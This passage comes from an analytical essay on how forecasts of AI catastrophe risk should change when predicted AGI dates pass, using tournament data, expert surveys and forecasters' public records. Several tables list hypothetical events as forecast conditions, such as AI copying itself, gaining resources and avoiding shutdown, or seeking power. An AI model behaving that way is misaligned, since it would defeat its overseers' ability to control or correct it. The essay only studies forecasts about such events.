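She can avoid this by deciding what her risk for each period means. If it includes everything she would infer from an arrival in that period, then when time passes without AGI, she should only reweight the periods. She should change the risks only for evidence beyond the date, such as a discovery about why AGI was late. If she has estimated a separate risk for each model, she should update the weights on the models and also allow for any extra safety research within each one. For example, if a year of research lowers the risk by half a percentage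 point under either model, three years lower both risks by 1.5 points and take the total from 22% to about 20.6%.

Rosenberg and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. They asked participants for the probability of catastrophe if a given event happened, and participants could consider only the event's own effect or everything it would imply about the world. Their written explanations suggested that most considered everything it would imply. New AI regulations, for instance, might reduce the risk but also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for governments to act. A forecaster who has already raised her estimate because of alarming incidents shouldn't raise it again when the regulations pass.

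Other people's revisions can cause the same problem. For the concerned group, the most informative event that could happen by 2030 was at least three of five named alignment researchers halving their own estimates of the risk. The group's median would be 6% if that happened and 32% if it didn't. But if the researchers halved their estimates because of a missed date that a participant had already taken into account, she should respond only to whatever else persuaded them.

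### "They were wrong about the date, so ignore them about the danger"

Critics can make this argument whenever a prominent prediction fails. It is appealing because an arrival date is one of the few parts of a forecast about AI danger that anyone can check in time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field in which feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

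The argument works only if the forecaster missed by the standard of her own published probabilities, someone else did better, and the reasoning behind her date also produced her estimate of the danger. The last condition is the hardest to meet.

Suppose a reader's own estimate of the risk is 10%, and a forecaster's is 40%. He thinks there is a 50% chance that her judgment of the danger is sound, so he settles on 25%. Then she misses her date, which was ten times as likely to happen if her dates were unsound as if they were sound, and his trust in her dates falls from 50% to 9%. If her risk estimate came from entirely separate reasoning, he should stay at 25%. If her dates and her risk estimate are either both sound or both unsound, he should drop to about 13%. If he thinks there is a 25% chance that they are linked in this way and a 75% chance that they are separate, his trust in her risk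 estimate becomes 0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 50%, or about 40%, and his own estimate becomes about 22%. Even if he stopped trusting her entirely, his estimate would fall only to his original 10%.

Some assumptions affect both estimates. Someone who believes that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development has reason to expect both an early date and a dangerous takeoff, and a miss that discredits this belief should make both seem less likely. A forecast of chip production mostly affects the date, while the belief that developers can't reliably control what goals an AI learns mostly affects the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This suggests that people's risk estimates depend on arguments about safety as well as on dates, though people who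 were already worried may have read more about safety.

A missed date is also weak evidence about the world if the forecaster didn't base it on a view of the world. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether experts have shortened their timelines because of actual progress or are continuing an old habit of placing AGI some 15 to 25 years away. If a date came from habit, missing it is a reason to ignore that person's future dates, but not evidence of a slower takeoff. Repeated surveys of the same people, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, may help separate the two explanations by showing who revises their forecasts in response to new evidence.

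### Accuracy and risk in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some direct evidence on whether good short-range forecasters hold different views about long-range danger. In a 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by the middle of that year. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to four results: scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

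| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent results would be. If they were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65. If any one result had made the others certain, the combined ratio would be only between two and four. At a 5% cut-off, the Olympiad result counts as a miss for the superforecasters but not for the experts.

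The superforecasters also gave the lower estimates of extinction risk from AI. A critic who dismisses worried forecasters because their dates were too early would therefore also have to dismiss these calmer forecasters, who expected slower progress than occurred. The institute found that the correlations between accuracy and views of the long-term risks were all close to zero, which counts against dismissing either group for its errors about timing.

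This doesn't settle the matter, partly because many of the 38 scored questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture rather than AI. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rule of predicting no change. A test on which that rule does well isn't a good way to find people who can foresee sudden change. Comparing AI risk estimates with accuracy on AI questions alone would be more relevant, but the four AI results are so closely related that they are little better than one observation.

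A series of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence of a faulty method than a single miss, since bad luck should produce errors in both directions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes two earlier contests, run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters predicted AI test scores. They underestimated progress in both the 2021 contest and the follow-up for 2023, and experts in the follow-up underestimated it even more than the forecasters did. In the institute's tournament, superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did, so neither group is reliably more accurate. These contests are a reason to move forecasts of AI capabilities earlier, but they can't show how dangerous those capabilities will be.

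The next group of tournament questions has a 2030 deadline. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1.

### What would change the skeptics' minds

The debate organized by Rosenberg and colleagues was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both sides could summarize each other's arguments well. But the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell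 only from 25% to 20%.

The two groups agreed that powerful AI was likely this century. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. If the groups swapped these probabilities, their risk estimates would hardly change. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, with a median year of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. One skeptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the next few centuries rather than this one.

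An early arrival should therefore raise the estimate of a skeptic who thinks that 2100 is too soon, but it need not make her a pessimist. Suppose she reached 0.1% by assuming a 10% chance that AI becomes capable of killing everyone by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would then do so. If she learned that AI would have this ability by 2040, her estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. That is still a twentieth of the concerned group's median, because her belief that a capable AI probably wouldn't kill everyone doesn't depend on when it arrives.

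The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption supports both late dates for AI and a low risk of sudden extinction, so a very early arrival would weaken the case for both. The concerned group often started from a comparison with the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. This comparison doesn't depend on when AI arrives, so AI could come decades late without weakening it. But the group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, and if their dates had come from such arguments too, a miss would be a reason to trust that kind of argument less.

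Participants also said how their estimates of the risk would change if various events happened. The table gives the median estimated probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 in each case. The deadline is 2070 for the event about 15% growth and 2030 for all the others. The researchers used participants' other answers to calculate the figures for events that don't happen.

| Event | Concerned: if it happens | If not | Skeptics: if it happens | If not |
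|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in a year | 26% | 20% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 10% | 26% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| A panel agrees on an in-principle solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

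A collapse in AI investment is the closest thing in the table to news of a long delay. It would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than half and halve the skeptics'. Evidence about AI's behavior would matter more to the skeptics, who would raise their estimate tenfold if testers found that AI could spread and evade control. But learning whether AI could do this would on average reduce the gap between the estimates of a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

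The skeptics' estimates were stable partly because a forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't give herself more than a 10% chance of later going above 1% without contradicting herself. Her estimate will probably stay low after any single surprise, and this alone doesn't mean she is ignoring evidence.

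The answers were also noisy. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four. One event, a pair of incidents in which AI killed a large and increasing number of people, appeared in both formats. If this happened, the concerned group's median rose to 37% in the quick version but fell to 17% in the longer one. The definitions may have differed, and some people may have thought the incidents would make governments act, but estimates that move in opposite directions are a good reason not to rely on any one row.

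### Which events would move an extinction forecast?

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, searched for informative events more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about early signs of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then forecast a short list more carefully. Eleven concerned experts also made forecasts on the short list, though only four to six answered any one question. The average estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts.

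The table shows the factor by which each group would multiply its estimate if an event happened. A value of 1 means no change.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI for seeking power by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
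| AI stops many people from voting, traveling or using their money by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response achieves little | 23.2 | Not asked |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

On average, visible harm changed the superforecasters' estimates a great deal, but the date on which AI matches people made no difference. Few people account for the large averages. The 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would go from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven would on average not change their estimates.

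A question can also have an answer that would change a forecast a lot, yet be uninformative because that answer is unlikely. *Value of information* accounts for this by measuring how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. McCaslin and colleagues express it as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from being told whether AI causes extinction. On that scale, whether AI matches people before 2040 scored 4.2% for the experts and 0.14% for the superforecasters, so the date gives the experts some information but the superforecasters almost none.

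Assuming no aligned AGI by 2070, the superforecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, while the experts raised theirs. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters saw the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. The experts' higher estimate makes sense if they were thinking more of worlds where AGI exists but isn't aligned. Two people can therefore reasonably revise the risk in opposite directions after the same missed date if they disagree about what the miss implies.

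The study has weaknesses beyond its size. It found no statistically significant differences in how informative the individual questions were. All eight superforecasters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence of what skeptics think. Participants' conditional forecasts often broke the rules of probability until the researchers prompted them to revise. For example, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the chance of some event at 20% can't put the risk given that event above 5%, because 20% of anything higher would exceed 1%.

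### "Only the date was wrong"

After a miss, a forecaster may claim that AGI will come later than she thought but will be just as dangerous. This is reasonable if her estimate of the danger is conditional on AGI arriving, the cause of the delay (perhaps a chip shortage) doesn't affect the danger, and she believes the extra time doesn't either.

When AGI takes longer to arrive than a forecaster predicted, her risk estimate should normally fall if it has a fixed deadline, or if she had argued that each year of safety research makes AGI safer. If she had expected a fast takeoff, she needs a reason why the delay doesn't make her doubt that expectation.

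A good way to test the claim is to ask how she would have reacted if AI had come early. If she would have seen that as a sign of a fast and dangerous takeoff, she has to take a late arrival as at least some reassurance. Otherwise her estimate could only go up, and she should have raised it already. Likewise, a skeptic who finds slow progress reassuring has to become more worried, even if only slightly, when progress turns out to be fast.

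The experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave AI a 60% chance of matching people before 2040, and on average their risk estimate would be 1.4 times as high if it did. For the two cases to average out to their current estimate of 16.8%, the estimate would have to be about 0.4 times as high if it didn't. That means roughly 24% if AI matches people by 2040 and 7% if it doesn't. These are averages over four experts, and the second figure is lower partly because less time would be left before 2100. But an expert with those views who reached 2040 without human-level AI couldn't consistently stay at 17% on the grounds that only the date had been wrong. The superforecasters' average did not depend on whether AI matched people by 2040, so a forecaster with their views could leave her estimate unchanged.

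## What have forecasters done after a miss?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about both dates and outcomes four times since 2016. In summer 2022, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2059 of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, that date moved up to 2047. Neither date has passed, so the researchers were reacting to fast progress rather than a missed prediction. Their answers are still the closest thing to a natural experiment on how risk estimates change when timelines shift a lot.

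### Earlier dates and a median of 5%

The 2016 and 2022 results in the table come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and the 2023 results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures for that survey come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

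| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Wait | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 5% (extremely bad effect) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years | 5% (extremely bad effect) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 5% (extremely bad effect); 5% (extinction or disempowerment) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) |

Grace and colleagues put the shift between 2022 and 2023 at 13 years, which implies a 2022 date of 2060 instead of 2059. The forecast date for automating every occupation has also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 and then 2098.

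The last column mixes two questions, neither of which sets a date. In one, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, extinction). In the other, they estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

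On the first question, the median stayed at 5% while the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier. That could happen even if every respondent thought AI would be more dangerous if it arrived earlier. Suppose a respondent said 5% in 2022 and thinks the risk shrinks by 2% of its value for each additional year HLMI takes to arrive. If she moves her timeline 13 years earlier, her estimate rises to 6.5%. Few people answer such questions with 6.5%, so she would probably round it to 5% again.

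Rounding can't explain the change in the mean, though. The same calculation would have raised the mean from 14% in 2022 to about 18%, but it fell to 9%. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. So the answers became noticeably less pessimistic as the dates moved closer, which the median alone doesn't show. The 2022 median would have doubled from 5% to 10% if three more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%.

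The doubling on the second question is just as unreliable. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The mean for the general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, wording alone could change the median by as much in 2023, when one of four versions of the risk question had a median of 10% and the others had a median of 5%. In the latest survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread as a sign that the field has no consensus for outsiders to rely on.

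Mean risk fell after the date shifted by 13 years and rose slightly after it shifted by five. If the date were the main influence on these answers, the larger shift should have come with the larger rise in risk. But the two changes come from different questions, and each survey reached different people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences, as the 2016 survey had, while the 2023 survey drew on six venues. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 responded, and the organizers think that employees of the leading AI companies were underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

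The choice of respondents can affect a survey's result far more than any plausible effect of the date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean answer to a version of the extinction question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. A 2019 survey reported in Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had a median of 2% for an extremely bad effect, although it used a different definition of HLMI.

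Survey respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts get the dates by fitting a curve to each person's pairs and then combining the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgment calls. The change from one survey to the next is more trustworthy than any single date if the analysts made the same choices each time.

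The surveys therefore show that AI researchers as a group did not become much more worried as soon as their forecast dates moved closer. They can't show how much an individual researcher's risk estimate depends on the date. To measure that, AI Impacts would have to survey the same people repeatedly or, as Lifland did in his forum thread, ask for a separate risk estimate for each arrival period.

### Forecasters who gave both numbers

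Individual forecasters' records avoid the problem of changing samples, but many forecasters publish a new date without a new risk estimate. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, which starts in 2018, contains only dates. The table pairs some of those dates with risk estimates the two men gave at about the same time. It also includes Cotra. Kokotajlo's 70% comes from Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), in the New York Times. The entries for November 2026 come from Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

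| Forecaster | When | Date forecast | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2022 | AGI by 2029, later 2027 | 90% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 50% if in 2060 or later |
| Kokotajlo | June 2024 | AGI by 2027 | 70% overall |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion in 2027 | No number |
| Lifland | Summer 2022 | AGI by 2050 | About 50% overall |
| Lifland | April 2025 | AGI by 2031 | None given with the date |
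| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI by 2040 | None given with the date |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Some evidence for superintelligence within a year | No number |

A rough calculation from Kokotajlo's first two rows suggests that he may have become somewhat less pessimistic about AGI arriving at any given date, even as he came to expect it sooner. His median in 2024 was 2027, so at least half of his probability was on years for which he had put the risk at about 90% in 2022. Even if all the rest had been on 2060 or later, where he had put the risk at 50%, his average risk would have been 70%. He surely expected much of the rest to fall before 2060, so his 2022 answers imply a figure above 70%. The outcome in the newspaper, AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, is also at least as broad as existential catastrophe, which should have raised his figure further. However, one round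 number from an interview is weak evidence of a change.

In Lifland's 2022 estimates, the risk falls by about 0.29 percentage points for each year later that AGI arrives. To be consistent with this, his overall estimate would have risen by 5.5 points, from about 50% to 56%, when his median moved from 2050 to 2031, assuming his whole timeline moved with it. When his median slipped to 2035 in November 2025, the estimate would have fallen by about one point, to just under 55%. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten would have reported 50% in both 2022 and November 2025, although the median had moved 15 years earlier. Forecasters who keep the same p(doom) while their dates move by a few years may therefore just be rounding.

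The tone of public warnings changed much more in November 2026, after METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. Kokotajlo said he was "scared, sad, and angry" that the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, now seemed likely to come in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Because his warning covers a fixed period, his concern could have grown simply because he expects powerful AI sooner. Cotra said that if AI goes through such a feedback loop, she expects the resulting systems to be able to overpower humanity very easily. That warning doesn't depend on when the loop happens, so she could have believed it just as strongly when she expected the loop to come in 2040.

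Mother Jones also reports that, even among people worried about AI takeover, the consensus is still that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. So the louder warnings are evidence that influential forecasters expect AI sooner, but not that they have raised their estimates of the risk if AGI is built.

### Approaching and receding dates

Metaculus forecasts of general AI have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 the forecasts had gone from about 50 years away to about five, or around 2030, even for a demanding version that requires skill with robots. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system, roughly two years later than the 2025 forecasts.

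The passage of time alone can explain most of that movement. With a constant hazard rate, the median moves a year later for every year without AGI. The two readings were one to one and a half years apart, so perhaps a year of the movement remains to be explained by evidence of slower progress or a change in who was forecasting. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates likewise moved later during 2025 and then earlier by April 2026.

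In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions, made from 1950 to 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If people in every decade expect AI in twenty years, the expected date gets a year later every year. Newcomers with twenty-year forecasts could produce this pattern even if nobody postponed their own date, because people who think AI is two hundred years away rarely publish predictions, and people whose dates have passed may stop making them.

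Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, and found no support for it. Their best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so their paper isn't evidence that expertise makes no difference in AI forecasting.

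The AI Impacts surveys don't follow the twenty-year pattern. If the researchers had simply kept a habitual wait, it would have stayed at 45 years, and the 2024 answers would have pointed to 2069. Instead it shrank to 18 years. Kokotajlo's record departs from the pattern even more clearly. From November 2020 to January 2026, every median that the AI Futures Project lists for him fell between 2027 and the end of 2030, so his wait shrank from about ten years to about five. (The first of these medians was for a "point of no return", which he might have expected before AGI.)

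### How experts explain a failed prediction

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports how they responded when their forecasts were wrong. In one set of studies, the experts first estimated how likely an outcome was if their own understanding of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if the most influential rival view was correct. They also said how confident they were in their own view. Together, these answers determine how much an expert should change her mind once the outcome is known.

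Tetlock found that, after a failed prediction, experts who drew on many different ideas made roughly three-fifths of the change in confidence implied by the probabilities they had given. Experts who explained most things with one big idea made only about a fifth. Suppose an expert is 75% confident in her view, and thinks a country has an 80% chance of breaking up within ten years if she is right but only 20% if her rival is. If the country is still united after ten years, her confidence should fall to 43%, because that result is four times as likely if her rival is right (0.8 / 0.2). The first kind of expert would fall only to about 56%, and the second to about 69%.

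Tetlock identified seven defenses that experts gave for keeping their views. The table applies each defense to a forecaster whose predicted date for AGI has passed, and shows when it would be fair.

| Defense | What she might say | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed that investment would keep growing." | She stated the condition in advance |
| An outside shock intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips." | She would excuse a rival for the same shock |
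| It almost happened | "We were one breakthrough short." | Her intermediate predictions came true |
| Off on timing | "It's still coming." | She had left enough probability for later dates |
| The world is too unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI." | Her forecast was already very uncertain |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn people too early than too late." | She is defending the warning, not the probability |
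| Unlikely things happen | "I only said 80%." | Her other 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time |

Experts used the timing defense whenever an event could still happen. Canada hadn't broken up, but people who had predicted it could argue that Quebec would leave at the next attempt. The defense is honest if the forecaster's published distribution allowed for the delay. Kokotajlo put 10% of his probability after 2050, so if the AI hasn't arrived by 2035, he can fairly say that he allowed for a late arrival, though he would have to accept that rivals with later dates had forecast better. A forecaster who had given 99% by 2030 couldn't fairly use this defense. Whether she should also change her estimate of the danger depends on why the AI was late.

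Forecasters should also apply the same defenses to their successes as to their misses. Experts whose predictions had failed found these arguments much more convincing than experts whose predictions had come true did. Those who had been right seldom remarked that the opposite had almost happened, or that their success was a matter of timing. If a forecaster thinks that being off by a year or two is weak evidence about her understanding of AI, she shouldn't claim much credit if AGI arrives in exactly the year she named.

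Experts in Tetlock's studies also remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were, so a written record is important. Even the AI Futures Project had to reconstruct some early medians. Its figure of about 2070 for Kokotajlo's median in 2018 is a guess based on the 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus.

For *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter followed a small group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted that a great flood would come in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. According to the book, the failed prophecy strengthened the members' faith, and they began trying to win converts. Many writers have since used the story to explain why people cling to beliefs after a failed prediction.

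Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. The group had sought converts well before the date, and after the failure it soon broke up and Martin recanted. The researchers had also interfered by supplying fake psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. *When Prophecy Fails* is therefore poor evidence that a missed date makes believers more committed. Tetlock's experts are a better guide to AI forecasters in any case, because they gave probabilities and most of them did change their minds, though by too little.

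### Small steps and strong evidence

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, analyzed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. Less accurate forecasters tended either to confirm their first estimate or to change it rarely and by a lot.

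This doesn't prove that smaller steps make a forecaster more accurate. People who made small changes did better because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. The questions were also about events that would be settled fairly soon, and relevant news arrived steadily, while a forecaster of AGI might have to respond to a single report that justifies a large change.

A long series of small changes can be a sign of slow updating. The medians that the AI Futures Project lists for Lifland moved in five steps, all in the same direction, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo made most of his revision at once, going from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. We can't tell from this which of them forecast better, but if AGI arrives around 2030, Kokotajlo's larger step will have brought him close to the right date several years before Lifland.

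Whether people react too much or too little depends partly on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. The paper's explanation is that people usually know which way to change their minds but are unsure how far, so they treat every piece of evidence as closer to average strength than it is.

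A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could affect an AI forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a typical piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. She judges the strength of each piece of evidence to be halfway between 3 and its true ratio on a logarithmic scale, so she treats a ratio of L as √(3L). The table shows how she would revise the probability of a hypothesis she initially gives a 50% chance.

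| Evidence | True ratio | Correct new probability | Ratio she perceives | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year without AGI | 1.1 | 52% | 1.8 | 64% |
| AGI arriving very early | 10 | 91% | 5.5 | 85% |

The first error could get worse over time. Ten quiet years with a ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of only 2.6. If she overreacted in the same way every year, she would behave as if the ratio were about 390 and become almost certain that AGI was far off. If she judged all ten years together at the end, she would treat the ratio as 2.8, close to the correct value. A forecaster who prefers to revise every year can avoid the error by writing down how probable each rival view made that year's events and calculating the revision from those probabilities.

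## How do forecasts for animals and digital minds depend on the date?

A forecast of how AI will turn out for people is a poor guide to how it will turn out for animals. Industrial technology made people much richer, but it also made factory farming possible. AI could likewise help people and harm animals, even if its developers succeed in giving it human values. Adrià Moret points out that plans for a superintelligence that does what humans would want could leave out both animals and *digital minds*, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience.

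The forum post *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* singles out futures that are good enough for people but still bad for animals, and separates them from doom, utopia and futures without AGI. A forecast for animals can be built from similar pieces:

P(W) = P(H) × P(W | H) + P(B) × P(W | B) + P(N) × P(W | N)

W means the future is good for animals. H means AGI arrives before some horizon and goes well for people, B means it arrives before then and goes badly for them, and N means it doesn't arrive before then. Each of the six probabilities on the right side of the equation can depend on the date differently.

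The table shows this with invented numbers and a horizon of 2060. Two forecasters agree about everything that concerns people. They also agree that animals have a 5% chance of a good future if AGI goes badly for people, and a 15% chance if there is no AGI. They disagree only about how animals will fare if AGI goes well for people.

| | AGI expected around 2030 | AGI expected around 2045 |
|---|---|---|
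| AGI arrives and goes well for people | 54% | 49% |
| AGI arrives and goes badly for people | 36% | 21% |
| No AGI by 2060 | 10% | 30% |
| First forecaster: good for animals if good for people | 25% | 40% |
| Second forecaster: good for animals if good for people | 40% | 30% |
| First forecaster: good for animals overall | 17% | 25% |
| Second forecaster: good for animals overall | 25% | 20% |

The later date raises the first forecaster's estimate by eight points and lowers the second's by five. The first might expect fifteen more years of campaigning to make people care more about animals. The second might share the impression of Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering, who said in the live online *AGI & Animals Symposium* (Tremlett, 2026) that people with pro-animal views seemed overrepresented at Anthropic. If AGI comes soon, one of today's leading companies, possibly Anthropic,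 is more likely to build it.

The 5% for futures that go badly for people is also open to dispute. In *AGI & Animals: Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2026), Jim Buhler pointed out that an AI that took over would probably end animal farming, because it would kill or disempower the farmers. Someone who counts the end of farmed animals' suffering as a good outcome for animals might replace the 5% with 60%. The first forecaster's overall estimate would then be 37% in both columns, so it would not depend on the date.

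### The 2026 debate

The discussion thread was part of a debate that the Effective Altruism Forum held from 23 to 29 March 2026. *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* gave the original statement as "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals", with "probably" meaning a 70% chance. Users voted by placing themselves on a scale from disagree to agree. One user objected that a scale made no sense for this statement, since anyone who put the chance at 60% should simply disagree and anyone who put it at 80% should agree. The organizers dropped the word "probably".

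Positions on the scale still can't be read as probabilities. Michael Dickens, whose estimate was about 70%, reasoned that he belonged in the exact middle. Buhler voted 0% but didn't expect a bad outcome. He thought nobody has good reason to believe either answer. Another participant saw a small majority on the "disagree" side of the final vote, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree".

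The written estimates are more useful. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance that animals do well if humans do at about 30% in *If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for (wild) animals?*, while Tristan Katz put it at 20%. Aidan Kankyoku agreed with Dickens on 70%, but thought the remaining risk justified work on AI and animals specifically.

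Eckerström Liedholm counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now. His standard for animals is higher, because the ratio of good to bad experiences must rise meaningfully and good experiences must outweigh bad ones. These definitions could explain part of the gap between his estimate and other people's. If people lived much as they do today and factory farms became slightly less cruel, he would count that as going well for humans but not for animals.

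He mainly argues that if AGI goes well for humans, it will most likely do so by adopting values close to those of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. He cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, of which only two explicitly mentioned animal welfare, though Anthropic has since added a reference to it in the document that guides its Claude models. He worries most about wild animals. AGI might make animal farming obsolete by making it cheaper to produce meat without animals, but that wouldn't help wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predators.

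He guesses that the sooner AGI arrives, the worse it will be for animals, even if it goes well for humans. If AGI came within about five years and went well for people, he expects it would have been a narrow success, with little time to think about animals. This guess is about P(W | H). Whether a later date is safer for people is a separate question, though an early AGI could lower both P(W | H) and the chance that things go well for people.

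Dickens's estimate also depends on the date. In Dickens (2026), *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, he estimates how animals would fare under an aligned superintelligence. He gives a 30% probability to worlds where AI takes a long time or people pause it on purpose, so that researchers can find a deep solution to alignment. Animals then have an 80% chance of a good outcome. He gives 15% to worlds where alignment turns out to be easy and today's methods are enough, and there he puts the chance for animals at 50%. The average is

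(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) / 45% = 70%

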